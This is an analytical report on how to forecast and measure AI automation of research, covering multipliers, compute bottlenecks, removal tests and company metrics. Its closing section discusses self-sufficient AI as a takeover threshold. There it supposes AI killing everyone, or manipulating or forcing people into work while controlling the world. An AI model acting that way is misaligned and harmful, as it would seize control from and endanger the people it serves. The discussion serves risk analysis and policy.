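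The figure of 3.6 also assumes that the researcher waits while the machine works. A researcher with several projects could choose experiments for one while copies of the machine worked on the others. Thomas Kwa assumes this kind of parallel work in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026. In his model, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do and never wait for AI, so the labour multiplier is 1/(1 − *f*). For the ten-skill machine, this gives a multiplier close to 10.

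But checking the machine's work reduces the speedup. If checking takes the team 5% of the original year, the multiplier falls from 3.6 to 3.0. With a machine 100 times as fast as a person, it falls from 9.2 to 6.3, so the same amount of checking lowers the multiplier more when the machine is faster.

The automated share is also easy to misjudge, because it is a share of the hours people would have spent without AI. Researchers who have already handed half of their old work to AI may say that AI could do half of what they do now. The automated share is then 75%, not 50%.

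### When more of one task can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but a real laboratory would change the proportions if one task became much faster. When writing code takes weeks, a team argues about which version of an idea to test, but when it takes minutes, the team might test all of them. This is the same kind of substitution as using search to make up for poor research taste.

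Economists measure how easy such trades are with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the laboratory does about σ% more of it relative to the other. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two correspond to *f* and *s*, and the third to a low σ. A standard formula, which assumes that σ is constant, combines all three:

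*M* = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

The formula averages the team's speeds on the two kinds of work, which are 1 for tasks that people do and *s* for tasks that AI does. It weights each speed by that work's share of the original time. This average is the same generalised mean that Fourati applied to test scores, with *p* equal to σ − 1, so a low σ gives the slow tasks more influence. The formula assumes that the team divides its time optimally between the tasks.

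With σ = 0, there is no substitution and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes *s*ᶠ, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Suppose AI does half the work 100 times as fast as people. Without substitution, the labour multiplier is about 2. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the team keeps spending half its time on each kind of work, so it gets 100 times as much of one and the same amount of the other. Under the formula, this amounts to √100, or 10, times as much research as before.

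The AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model on which Kwa based his simpler one, falls between these two cases. According to METR, it allows a little substitution between coding tasks, equivalent to σ = 1/3.

| Automated share and speed-up | No substitution (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 50%, *s* = 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 10 |
| *f* = 90%, *s* = 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
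| *f* = 90%, *s* = 100 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 63 |

The choice of σ hardly matters when the machine is five times as fast as people, but it can change the labour multiplier sevenfold when the machine is 100 times as fast. Substitution also raises the limit that the multiplier approaches as the machine gets faster. With 90% of the work automated, that limit is 10 without substitution and about 32 with σ = 1/3, while the Cobb-Douglas case has no limit.

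The Cobb-Douglas figure of 10 is hard to believe for some pairs of tasks. A hundred times as much code does little for a team with no more ideas to test, unless the extra code lets it test each idea much better. The figure is more believable for pairs such as running experiments and predicting their results, because a team that can run every experiment has less need to predict the results. A single σ for all research is therefore a rough average over many pairs of tasks.

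### Computing power as a second limit

A larger labour multiplier does not give the laboratory any more chips. Forecasters often represent this by writing research output as

*R* = *L*ᵃ × *C*ᶻ

where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power, and the exponents *a* and *z* set how much each one matters. If the amount of computing power stays the same, multiplying labour by *M* multiplies output by *M*ᵃ. With *a* = 0.25, a labour multiplier of 10 gives only about 1.8 times the output. Doubling the output requires a labour multiplier of 16, and so AI has to do fifteen sixteenths of the work, about 94%, even if it does its part instantly.

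| Exponent on labour, *a* | Output from a labour multiplier of 10 | Automated share needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.3 times | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 94% |
| 0.35 | 2.2 times | 86% |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 72% |

All four values are in use or within the range of one forecaster's assumptions. In METR's model, labour's share of the two exponents is between 0.12 and 0.35, and Kwa describes his parameters as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, taken from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Depending on the value, doubling research output requires between 72% and nearly 100% automation.

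A survey of researchers at OpenAI offers another way to estimate the exponent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If either loss would reduce output equally, then 0.7ᶻ = 0.6ᵃ. With exponents that add up to 1, *a* is about 0.41, between Kwa's range and Greenblatt's value. This is indirect evidence at best, because it combines the medians of two hypothetical questions, and people may not know what they would do with less computing power.

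Some of the disagreement may come from treating all labour as alike. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast would make progress seven times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.57. They estimate that also having 30 times as many researchers would speed progress up by only a further factor of three, which implies an exponent of about 0.32. It makes sense that the second exponent is lower, because many research steps must be done in order. Faster researchers get through the whole sequence sooner, but extra researchers mostly cannot start a step until someone has finished the one before. The right exponent therefore depends on whether AI makes each researcher faster or gives the laboratory the equivalent of more researchers.

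The evidence behind the factor of seven is thin. It starts from an informal Slack poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power. They then extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the computing power. Multiplying 0.22 by thirty gives about seven.

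Answers to a second question in the same poll suggest that the formula may be wrong. If output follows a power of computing power, and cutting computing power to a tenth reduces research speed to 0.6 times its original level, then increasing it tenfold should raise speed to about 1.7 times that level. The median answer was 1.18. Six people may be too few to support a conclusion, but this result is what one would expect if a laboratory needs staff and chips in closer to fixed proportions, since extra chips would then be of little use to the same staff.

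The AI Futures Model treats labour and computing power as slightly harder to substitute for each other than the power formula implies. Eli Lifland told Kwa that under the power formula, unlimited computing power would give a fixed staff unlimited progress, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa finds it less implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he models, so the choice of formula has little effect on his results. This argument is reasonable for a long forecast in which both inputs grow, but less convincing for a sudden jump in automation at a laboratory that cannot get more chips for a year.

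Growth in computing power can also hide the effect of automation from somebody who watches only the rate of progress. In METR's model, computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029. With *z* = 0.75, one year of this growth doubles research output, the same gain as when AI takes over 94% of the labour with *a* = 0.25.

Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to expand computing power for research in proportion. If labour and computing power both rise tenfold and their exponents add up to 1, output rises tenfold. The figure of 1.8 is therefore the effect before the company buys more chips, and the eventual effect could be much larger if enough chips are for sale.

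### From research output to better AI

The progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI software improves when AI helps with the research than it would otherwise. At any moment it equals the output multiplier *M*ᵃ, because the laboratory works on the same problems with the same chips in both cases. Over time, better AI can take over more of the research, but further improvements also get harder to find.

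METR's model includes both. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is proportional to *R*/*A*ᵝ, where *R* is research output and β is between 0.3 and 1. If β is 0.5 and algorithms become four times as efficient, the same research output improves them half as fast. The automated share rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

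With the most favourable values, effective compute needs to rise only 4.5 times and β is 0.3. If the whole rise comes from better algorithms, the ceiling on the labour multiplier goes from 2 to 3.7, which raises research output by 17% when *a* is 0.25. But the growing difficulty cuts the growth rate by 36%, so progress is about a quarter slower than before. In this model, more computing power has to make up the difference.

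With *a* = 0.55, the result can be different once people have little work left. Another 4.5-fold rise in effective compute then cuts the remaining human work by a factor of about 2.7. By the same method, progress becomes about 10% faster, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Whether automated research keeps speeding itself up therefore depends on the exponent *a*, which nobody knows to within a factor of two.

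### Can 100 times faster coding make research five times faster?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's best-known estimate is for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder. The company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding as a whole would become about 100 times as fast and progress in AI software five times as fast.

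Coding would have to take up about 81% of the work for Amdahl's law alone to produce a fivefold speed-up, and Kokotajlo and Lifland do not claim that it does. They say the coder would hardly relieve the bottlenecks of waiting for experiments, analysing results and deciding what to do next. Most of their speed-up comes from changes that a laboratory could make to its research if writing code took almost no time or effort.

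| Change | Estimated effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |
| Combined | 5.8 times (3.4 to 10) |

Faster coding would let a research team make better use of its chips. Suppose a company's most important team has a fifth of the company's chips. Giving it all of them would make it perhaps only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle or do less important work while people wrote the next experiment. If writing the code took almost no time, the next experiment could start as soon as the last one ended, and the team might go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's other ways to speed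 up research include catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear.

These ideas are sensible, and they explain how labour could partly make up for a shortage of chips, but multiplying several guesses is risky. The total would be 1.9 if every factor were at the low end of its range and 18 if every factor were at the high end. The stated range of 3.4 to 10 is narrower because it allows for high guesses cancelling out low ones, which is unlikely if the same optimism affected all of them.

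Kokotajlo and Lifland's other results suggest that the method overestimates the progress multiplier. For an AI that could do all of AI research, it gave a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high and used 25, based mostly on surveys. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a company with 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates for separate factors multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimate of overall progress was about five. Reducing the 5.8 in the same proportion would give about two.

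Kokotajlo and Lifland list the implausible 417 among the limitations of their estimate. They also note that five could be too low, because the coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments. Still, under the power formula, making progress five times as fast with the same chips would require a labour multiplier of about 19 with *a* = 0.55, and 625 with *a* = 0.25.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who expects slower progress, objects to such high speed-ups in general. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the post, a commenter who agreed with the critic gave a numerical example. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at 40, and of little help with the other ten. If these ten make up at least 1% of the work, progress can become at most 100 times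 as fast. The commenter accepted that choosing experiments very well could partly compensate for slow execution, but thought a complex process would still depend on its slowest step.

Defenders of the forecast replied that the AI it describes would have no such weak activities. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher is defined as being as good as the best human at every part of the job and 30 times as fast. Even its weakest activity would take a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the ceiling in the example from 100 to 3,000. On this view, the real limit is computing power. A commenter, apparently one of the forecasters, also replied to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks, but added that they were "very uncertain". In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic conceded having misread the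 definition in the original post, but still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept.

The defenders' reply is correct for the superhuman researcher, which leaves no work for people. But it does not support the earlier claim about the superhuman coder, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. For a forecaster interested in partial automation, the factor of five is the important claim, and it depends on whether a laboratory can reorganise its research as thoroughly as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

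### Anthropic's scenarios for the sciences

In November 2026 Anthropic published similar estimates for many sciences. *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's models, and the company also surveyed 528 scientists. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains the calculation in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). The team divided science into 7,262 tasks. Survey respondents rated, on a five-step scale from none to all, how much of a task AI could take over, and the team matched these ratings to the tasks according to how well AI can do them. The team concluded that current AI could take on between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%.

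If every scientist used AI to this extent, output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science, 1.41 times in chemistry and 1.35 times in the arts. In a second scenario, scientists hand over 75% of their non-physical work to AI, and output rises about eightfold in computer science and two- or threefold in laboratory sciences and medicine. In a third, AI does all the non-physical work. Computer science, mathematics, economics and several other fields reach 15 to 16 times their current output, but biology, chemistry and materials science reach only three to four times, because about 40% of their work is physical.

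These results differ from simple Amdahl figures partly because the speed-up in Anthropic's model is a ratio of costs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model holds the research budget constant. An hour of a researcher's time costs $95, and AI can do the same work in 0.2 hours at $30 an hour, or $6. A dollar spent on AI therefore buys about 16 times as much work as a dollar spent on people, which is the maximum speed-up from full automation. If the cost of AI fell by half, this limit would double. In the time-based version of Amdahl's law, only the speed of the machine limits the speed-up from full automation.

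Using this cost ratio of 15.8 as *s* in the substitution formula shows how much of the remaining difference comes from substitution. The first two rows below assume that the fields with the smallest and largest gains also have the smallest and largest automated shares.

| Scenario | Automated share | No substitution | Cobb-Douglas | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI, arts | 27% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
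| Current AI, statistics | 52% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.02 |
| 75% of non-physical work, computer science | 75% | 3.4 | 7.9 | About 8 |
| All non-physical work, chemistry | 60% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 3 to 4 |
| All non-physical work, computer science | Close to 100% | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15 to 16 |

The figures for current AI almost exactly match Amdahl's law, but the eightfold increase in computer science exceeds the law's limit. Without substitution, people who still do a quarter of the work would limit the gain to four times, even if AI cost nothing. The figure for chemistry is also above its limit of 2.5. In these scenarios, scientists must be able to substitute cheap work for expensive work, for instance by analysing far more data from each physical experiment. No single value of σ reproduces all the published figures, so the simple formula captures only part of Anthropic's model.

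The eightfold scenario therefore assumes much easier substitution than the estimates for current AI do. Anyone who quotes it as the effect of 75% automation also assumes that scientists can work around the other 25%.

According to Radar Digital, the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses that scientists test. The first omission matters greatly for research on leading AI models, where the equipment is computing power. If Anthropic's 16-fold increase is treated as a labour multiplier and the number of chips stays fixed, research output rises only twofold with *a* = 0.25 and about 4.6-fold with *a* = 0.55. Much of computer science needs few chips, so the higher figure may be right for the field as a whole but much too high for an AI laboratory.

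### The last human tasks

Many economists doubt that automating most tasks will be enough for very fast progress. They call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. If computers had taken over a tenth of all work and become 100 million times as fast at it, this alone would have raised productivity sixfold in the Cobb-Douglas case of the substitution formula. A much smaller actual gain would suggest that cheap computation is a poor replacement for the other things people do at work.

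Jones and Tonetti (2026), in the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also argue from the history of important sectors of the American economy that weak links will restrain the growth that AI brings. They find that past productivity growth came mainly from improvements in machines, whose productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. In terms of Amdahl's law, a higher *f* helps largely because *s* keeps rising. Weak links may slow a laboratory less than they slow whole sectors, though, because researchers can redesign an experiment more easily than a society can redesign its hospitals or courts.

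One possible weak link in AI research is coming up with ideas and hypotheses. In Anthropic's study, this takes 7.1% of scientists' time but accounts for only 2.1% of the research sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. If people kept this one task and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the labour multiplier to about 14. People's attention could be another weak link. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic studied its own workforce and found that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. Faster agents would do little to shorten that wait, so it would help more to have agents that need fewer answers.

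The weak-link argument implies a limit on speed, but that limit can be high. A laboratory whose staff got 14 times as much work done would be in a very different position from one without AI, even though the AI still could not come up with good ideas. The limit also matters less when chips are scarce. With *a* = 0.25, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies the ceiling on labour by ten but research output by only 1.8. METR's model assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, yet it projects at least 300 times today's research output by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes a large part of that increase.

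Full automation remains a turning point for a different reason. As long as people do some of the work, a company that wants more research has to find more researchers or wait for AI to learn more of their tasks. Once AI does all the work, the company can add labour by running more copies, limited only by chips and the time experiments take. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the progress multiplier to rise from 5 with a superhuman coder to 25 with a superhuman researcher.

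## Ways to measure the research output AI adds

### Karnofsky's replacement for AGI

A few years before these forecasts, Holden Karnofsky proposed the full automation of research as a milestone to replace AGI in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) and defined it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

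Karnofsky chose this milestone for the effect he expected it to have. In his account, the number of human minds limits the pace of innovation, and that number grows slowly. Computers help researchers, but they cannot do everything it takes to have new ideas and make better computers. PASTA would remove the limit, because AI could design better AI and then run more copies of it. He thought this could make the present century the most important in history even if the AI fell short of general intelligence.

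The definition avoids some of the problems with HLMI. It doesn't depend on whether a machine can cut hair or wait on tables. A collection of systems also qualifies, so one model can make up for abilities another lacks. For example, one model could write papers while another looked for errors in them.

But PASTA is still an all-tasks threshold, because the systems together must do everything in science and technology that used to require a person. Its list of tasks is shorter than the one for HLMI but longer than a list of AI research tasks, since it seems to include laboratory work in fields such as chemistry. AI could take over all of AI research and still not be PASTA. Karnofsky expected AI systems to complement human researchers as they took on broader and broader tasks, but his definition doesn't measure how much they would add. His reason for requiring everything is also weaker than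 it seems, since research could speed up tenfold even if people still did a tenth of the work.

### Weeks of progress without AI

The progress multiplier directly measures the gain from partial automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by imagining two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. If the version without AI needs *N* weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the other makes in one week, the multiplier is *N*. The definition doesn't require a list of skills, and the multiplier rises a little whenever AI becomes a little more useful.

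An appendix sets conditions for the comparison. Neither version may add much computing power (perhaps 1%), so that extra chips do not count as help from AI. The version without AI can still run experiments on AI systems and use them to generate training data, because a company cannot do AI research without access to AI systems. That version cannot use AI from after 2024 to choose, design or program the experiments.

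Both versions also employ as many researchers as the company would have had if nobody had automated any research. Suppose hiring trends point to 1,000 researchers, but the company stopped at 500 because AI could do the rest of the work. A progress multiplier of 5 then means 1,000 researchers with AI would make progress five times as fast as 1,000 without it. The actual company, with its 500, would probably be somewhat slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this rule to keep the multiplier the same in different situations, and they concede that it makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular situation.

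The progress multiplier is easy to confuse with the labour multiplier, which is usually larger. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives a rough conversion from labour to progress. If AI triples the labour that goes into AI research, the gain is twice the original amount. The conversion reduces this gain by a quarter to account for scarce computing power, so software improves 2.5 times as fast. If software accounts for two fifths of AI progress and the other three fifths do not speed up, AI as a whole improves 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast.

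In this example, the labour multiplier is 3, the progress multiplier is 2.5, and overall AI progress is 1.6 times as fast as before. A company could truthfully publish any of these numbers as the speedup from AI. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt's best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if Anthropic's model Mythos made the company's employees work four times as fast.

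The gap is much wider for very large increases in labour. The five researchers expected 30 faster copies of each employee to produce about five times the progress, although this would be 900 times as much labour, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

Measuring the labour multiplier is difficult too, because AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. In a July note, METR (2026) defines researcher uplift as research output after the arrival of AI divided by output before it. METR's simplest formula is the Cobb-Douglas case, which splits work into coding and everything else. Suppose that coding takes 40% of researchers' time, and that AI makes it eight times as fast but helps with nothing else. The uplift is then 8^0.4, or about 2.3, compared with 1.5 under Amdahl's law and 8 if output is measured in lines of code.

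Observed acceleration is the rate of capability gains now divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. It compares rates at two different times, while the progress multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same time. The table gives three invented cases, with software progress in arbitrary units per year.

| Case | Earlier rate | Rate now | Rate now without AI | Observed acceleration | Progress multiplier |
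|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no help, but the company has more chips for experiments | 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| AI makes up for research getting harder | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI doubles the rate and nothing else changes | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The trend can therefore stay steady while AI helps a great deal, or speed up without any help from AI. Anyone with enough test results can calculate observed acceleration, but calculating the progress multiplier requires estimating the fourth column.

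### Removing the people or the machines

Removal tests estimate how far output would fall if all the people, or all the AI systems, were removed. The numbers above don't show what would happen without the people. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra uses removal tests to define milestones for any sector of the economy.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when removing the people would no longer stop all progress. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. A person can still draw against a chess program by playing the moves another program recommends, but then the person contributes nothing.

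Cotra had already used a removal test in her predictions for 2026. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". People could still be useful to such a company, and she pictures them setting broad goals, each requiring several years of a person's work or more, while thousands of AI agents run the experiments.

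The milestones are easier to compare on a scale where people and AI together produce 100 units of progress a year. If the same people would produce 50 units without AI, the progress multiplier is 100/50 = 2. The multiplier does not measure how much the AI would produce without the people.

| Output of AI without people | Effect of removing people | Milestone reached | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
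| 0 | Falls by 100% | None | 2 |
| 10 | Falls by 90% | Adequacy | 2 |
| 60 | Falls by 40% | Parity | 2 |
| 80 | Falls by 20% | Full automation (25% rule) | 2 |
| 110 | Rises by 10% | Supremacy | 2 |

In this example, AI reaches parity when it can produce more than 50 units alone, because removing the people would then reduce output by less than the 50 units the company would lose by removing the AI. The AI must produce more than 75 units alone for full automation of research and more than 100 for supremacy.

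The amount AI adds is therefore a separate quantity from the amount it can do alone. Cotra compares AI to farm machinery. She thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants, which by the same arithmetic gives tractors and other machines a multiplier above 10. Without people, the machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farmers and machines each make the other more productive.

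The order of the milestones depends on how much people could do without AI. If they would produce 80 alone, the progress multiplier is only 1.25, and AI reaches parity only when it can produce more than 80 by itself. Research would count as fully automated before that, at 75. If people would produce only 10 alone, AI reaches parity at just over 10, while still very poor at working alone. Cotra describes her 25% rule as somewhat stricter than parity. That is fair when AI roughly doubles progress, but the rule is much stricter than parity when AI adds far more than that.

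The ten-skill machine shows that AI can pass the 25% rule without being human-level. Suppose its score of 0.4 at choosing experiments means only that it takes two and a half times as long as a person. A project that takes people one year then takes the machine 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43 years alone, or 0.28 years if a person chooses the experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and the exponent on labour is 0.55, people alone produce 50 on the scale of 100 and the machine alone produces 79, so research counts as fully automated under the 25% rule.

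If the score of 0.4 instead means that the machine chooses worthless experiments, the machine produces nothing on its own and fails even the test of adequacy, but the progress multiplier is 2 in both cases.

The result also depends on how scarce chips are. With an exponent of 0.25, people alone would produce 73 and the machine alone 90. A laboratory whose progress depends mostly on chips loses little output by removing either its staff or its AI, so it can meet the 25% rule with weaker AI.

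Progress on benchmarks comes partly from larger training runs, which complicates the rule further. Suppose that 60% of AI progress comes from more computing power, in line with the conversion above. AI that only repeated the company's existing training methods on more chips each year might then sustain as much as 60% of the progress without new ideas. To reach 75%, it would have to replace only three eighths of the progress that comes from software. Anyone who applies the rule needs to decide whether growth in computing power counts. Cotra accepts that her definition could be more precise.

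Nobody is likely to carry out the tests, because a company has no reason to hand its research over to AI that can barely do it. AI could therefore reach adequacy without anyone noticing. A short trial could also be misleading, since agents that took over a queue of well-designed experiments might look productive until the queue ran out. When Cotra proposed the term "adequacy" in 2026, she thought AI agents had not reached it. She expected that if agents replaced all the people in AI research, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years.

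### Signs a company could record

Companies can look for signs of automation without laying off staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, some of the extent of automation and others of its effects on progress and on human oversight of research.

One proposal resembles a small-scale removal test. A company would give the same research tasks to people without AI, AI without people, and teams of both. The three results correspond to the 50, the unknown number and the 100 in the example above, but they would hold only for those tasks and people. Chan and colleagues point out that well-defined tasks favour AI working alone, while long, ambiguous tasks favour mixed teams. Skilled participants are also expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ.

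Other indicators would use information from a company's ordinary work.

| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time on coding and analysis, more on directing AI and checking its work | The company's priorities may have changed |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported savings of time on each kind of task | People may misjudge the savings |
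| Use of computing power | The company's own agents use more of it, relative to customers | Customer demand also affects the split |
| Spending | Computing costs make up more of the research budget | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| Number of researchers | Falls | It may rise until AI can do everything |
| Computing power needed for a fixed test score | Falls faster | AI may not be the cause |

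For the first indicator, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. This wouldn't rely on memory, but employees may object to it, and it would miss an idea that someone had on a walk. Hours are also a poor measure of effort or quality. A researcher might spend an hour less on a task but find the remaining time more tiring because it all goes into checking AI's work.

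Surveys are cheaper and could give a rough idea of the automated share by covering each part of the research process, from reading papers to debugging. Chan and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for a new tool can inflate estimates, and that people who are used to AI may underrate it. Researchers may also leave out the tasks that AI has taken over most completely, because they no longer regard them as part of their job.

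The spending indicator divides a company's computing costs for research by its total research spending. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because the share can rise even if AI has not taken over any work. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on computing has a share of 75%. If it spends another $4 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 87.5%. Data on how the company uses its chips would help to distinguish this kind of increase from automation, which should increase the computing power that goes to the company's own research agents.

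The number of researchers could rise even as AI automates more of their work. As long as some tasks still need people, AI may make each researcher more valuable and give companies a reason to hire more. A falling headcount would be stronger evidence of automation, though a shortage of money or a change of strategy could also explain it.

Most of these indicators track the share of research work that is automated more closely than they track research output, and the two rise far from proportionally. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost everything except one activity, such as setting the direction of research, which people still do. The indicators would show a lot of automation with little acceleration. If AI then took over that activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the indicators hardly moved. The indicators also mostly show automation that has already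 happened, so a company that waited for a clear signal might have little time left to act.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each has different faults. This should help with unrelated faults, such as a change in chip prices and a badly worded survey. It helps less when the company that collects all the data would rather report a low number, perhaps because it fears regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run some of the surveys or check the results.

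### No world without AI and no unit of research

Every estimate of what AI adds requires a comparison with what researchers would have produced without it. A company could approximate this by banning AI in half of its teams for three months. But those teams would still benefit from code and results that the others had produced with AI, so the experiment would tend to understate AI's contribution. The ban would also disrupt people who had organised their projects around AI. They might do worse than researchers who had never used it, which would overstate its contribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for some of this disruption by giving any new researchers in their imaginary company time to adapt.

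The comparison becomes more speculative over longer periods, because without AI a company would probably have chosen different projects as well as completing them more slowly. It might have put less effort into complicated software and more into ideas that need little code. Kokotajlo and Lifland recognise this problem and ask readers to reduce such differences to a single dimension.

The research output AI adds is hard to measure because research output has no agreed unit. Papers and code vary enormously in value. The progress multiplier partly avoids this problem by measuring progress in weeks of work, but someone still has to judge when the company without AI has caught up, and that judgment depends on which results they compare.

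A better measure is the computing power that a method saves, because researchers can express very different inventions as changes in effective compute. However, the saving depends on the size of the model. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computation. A laboratory could therefore record either figure for the same invention. Savings in computing power also don't measure the best result that AI can achieve. The computing power needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the highest score stayed at 75%.

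Measuring progress in weeks fails if AI makes discoveries that people could never make, because no number of weeks without AI would be enough, and the progress multiplier would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland are not sure how to deal with this. They suggest that a multiplier of a million might be a loose average for AI that is a thousand times as fast as people in some areas and infinitely faster in others. This problem mainly affects forecasts about superintelligence. In a laboratory where people still do part of the work, two careful estimates of the multiplier could differ by a factor of two because they define progress differently.

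### Whether AI could carry on alone

Even a perfectly measured progress multiplier of 100 would not show whether AI still depends on people, just as the value of tractors does not show whether they can farm without people. This gives Cotra a good reason to propose a more demanding threshold, self-sufficient AI, which could keep increasing its own numbers after every human had died. The threshold is meant for people who worry about AI taking over the world. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient.

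Self-sufficiency requires much more than research. The AI systems would have to keep their power stations running and replace worn-out equipment. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build data centres. Over longer periods they would need new sources of energy and materials, and perhaps protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

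Chan and colleagues mention a related measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which would indicate how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. In the removal tests, this is close to adequacy for the whole industry that produces AI. Cotra treats AI research and AI production as separate domains because AI could be better off without human researchers while still depending on human miners and electricians.

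The threshold is broad, but it is lower than HLMI in one respect. AI only has to do every necessary task well enough for its population to grow, not better or more cheaply than people do, and it may work around a missing skill if it can. A machine that could not cut hair would not qualify as HLMI but could still be self-sufficient.

Self-sufficient AI is less closely linked to takeover than to extinction. AI that still needed people could manipulate or force them into doing the work it could not do, or it could control the world while people still handled important physical jobs. Cotra accepts both possibilities and says that nobody should wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she calls it a late milestone and expects weaker versions to be more useful to policymakers. One weaker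 version measures how many people a given population of AI systems still needs and how much those people have to know.

Cotra suggests a population of AI systems that relies on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, but it would need far more people, probably tens of millions. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. Work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world would also need people on site.

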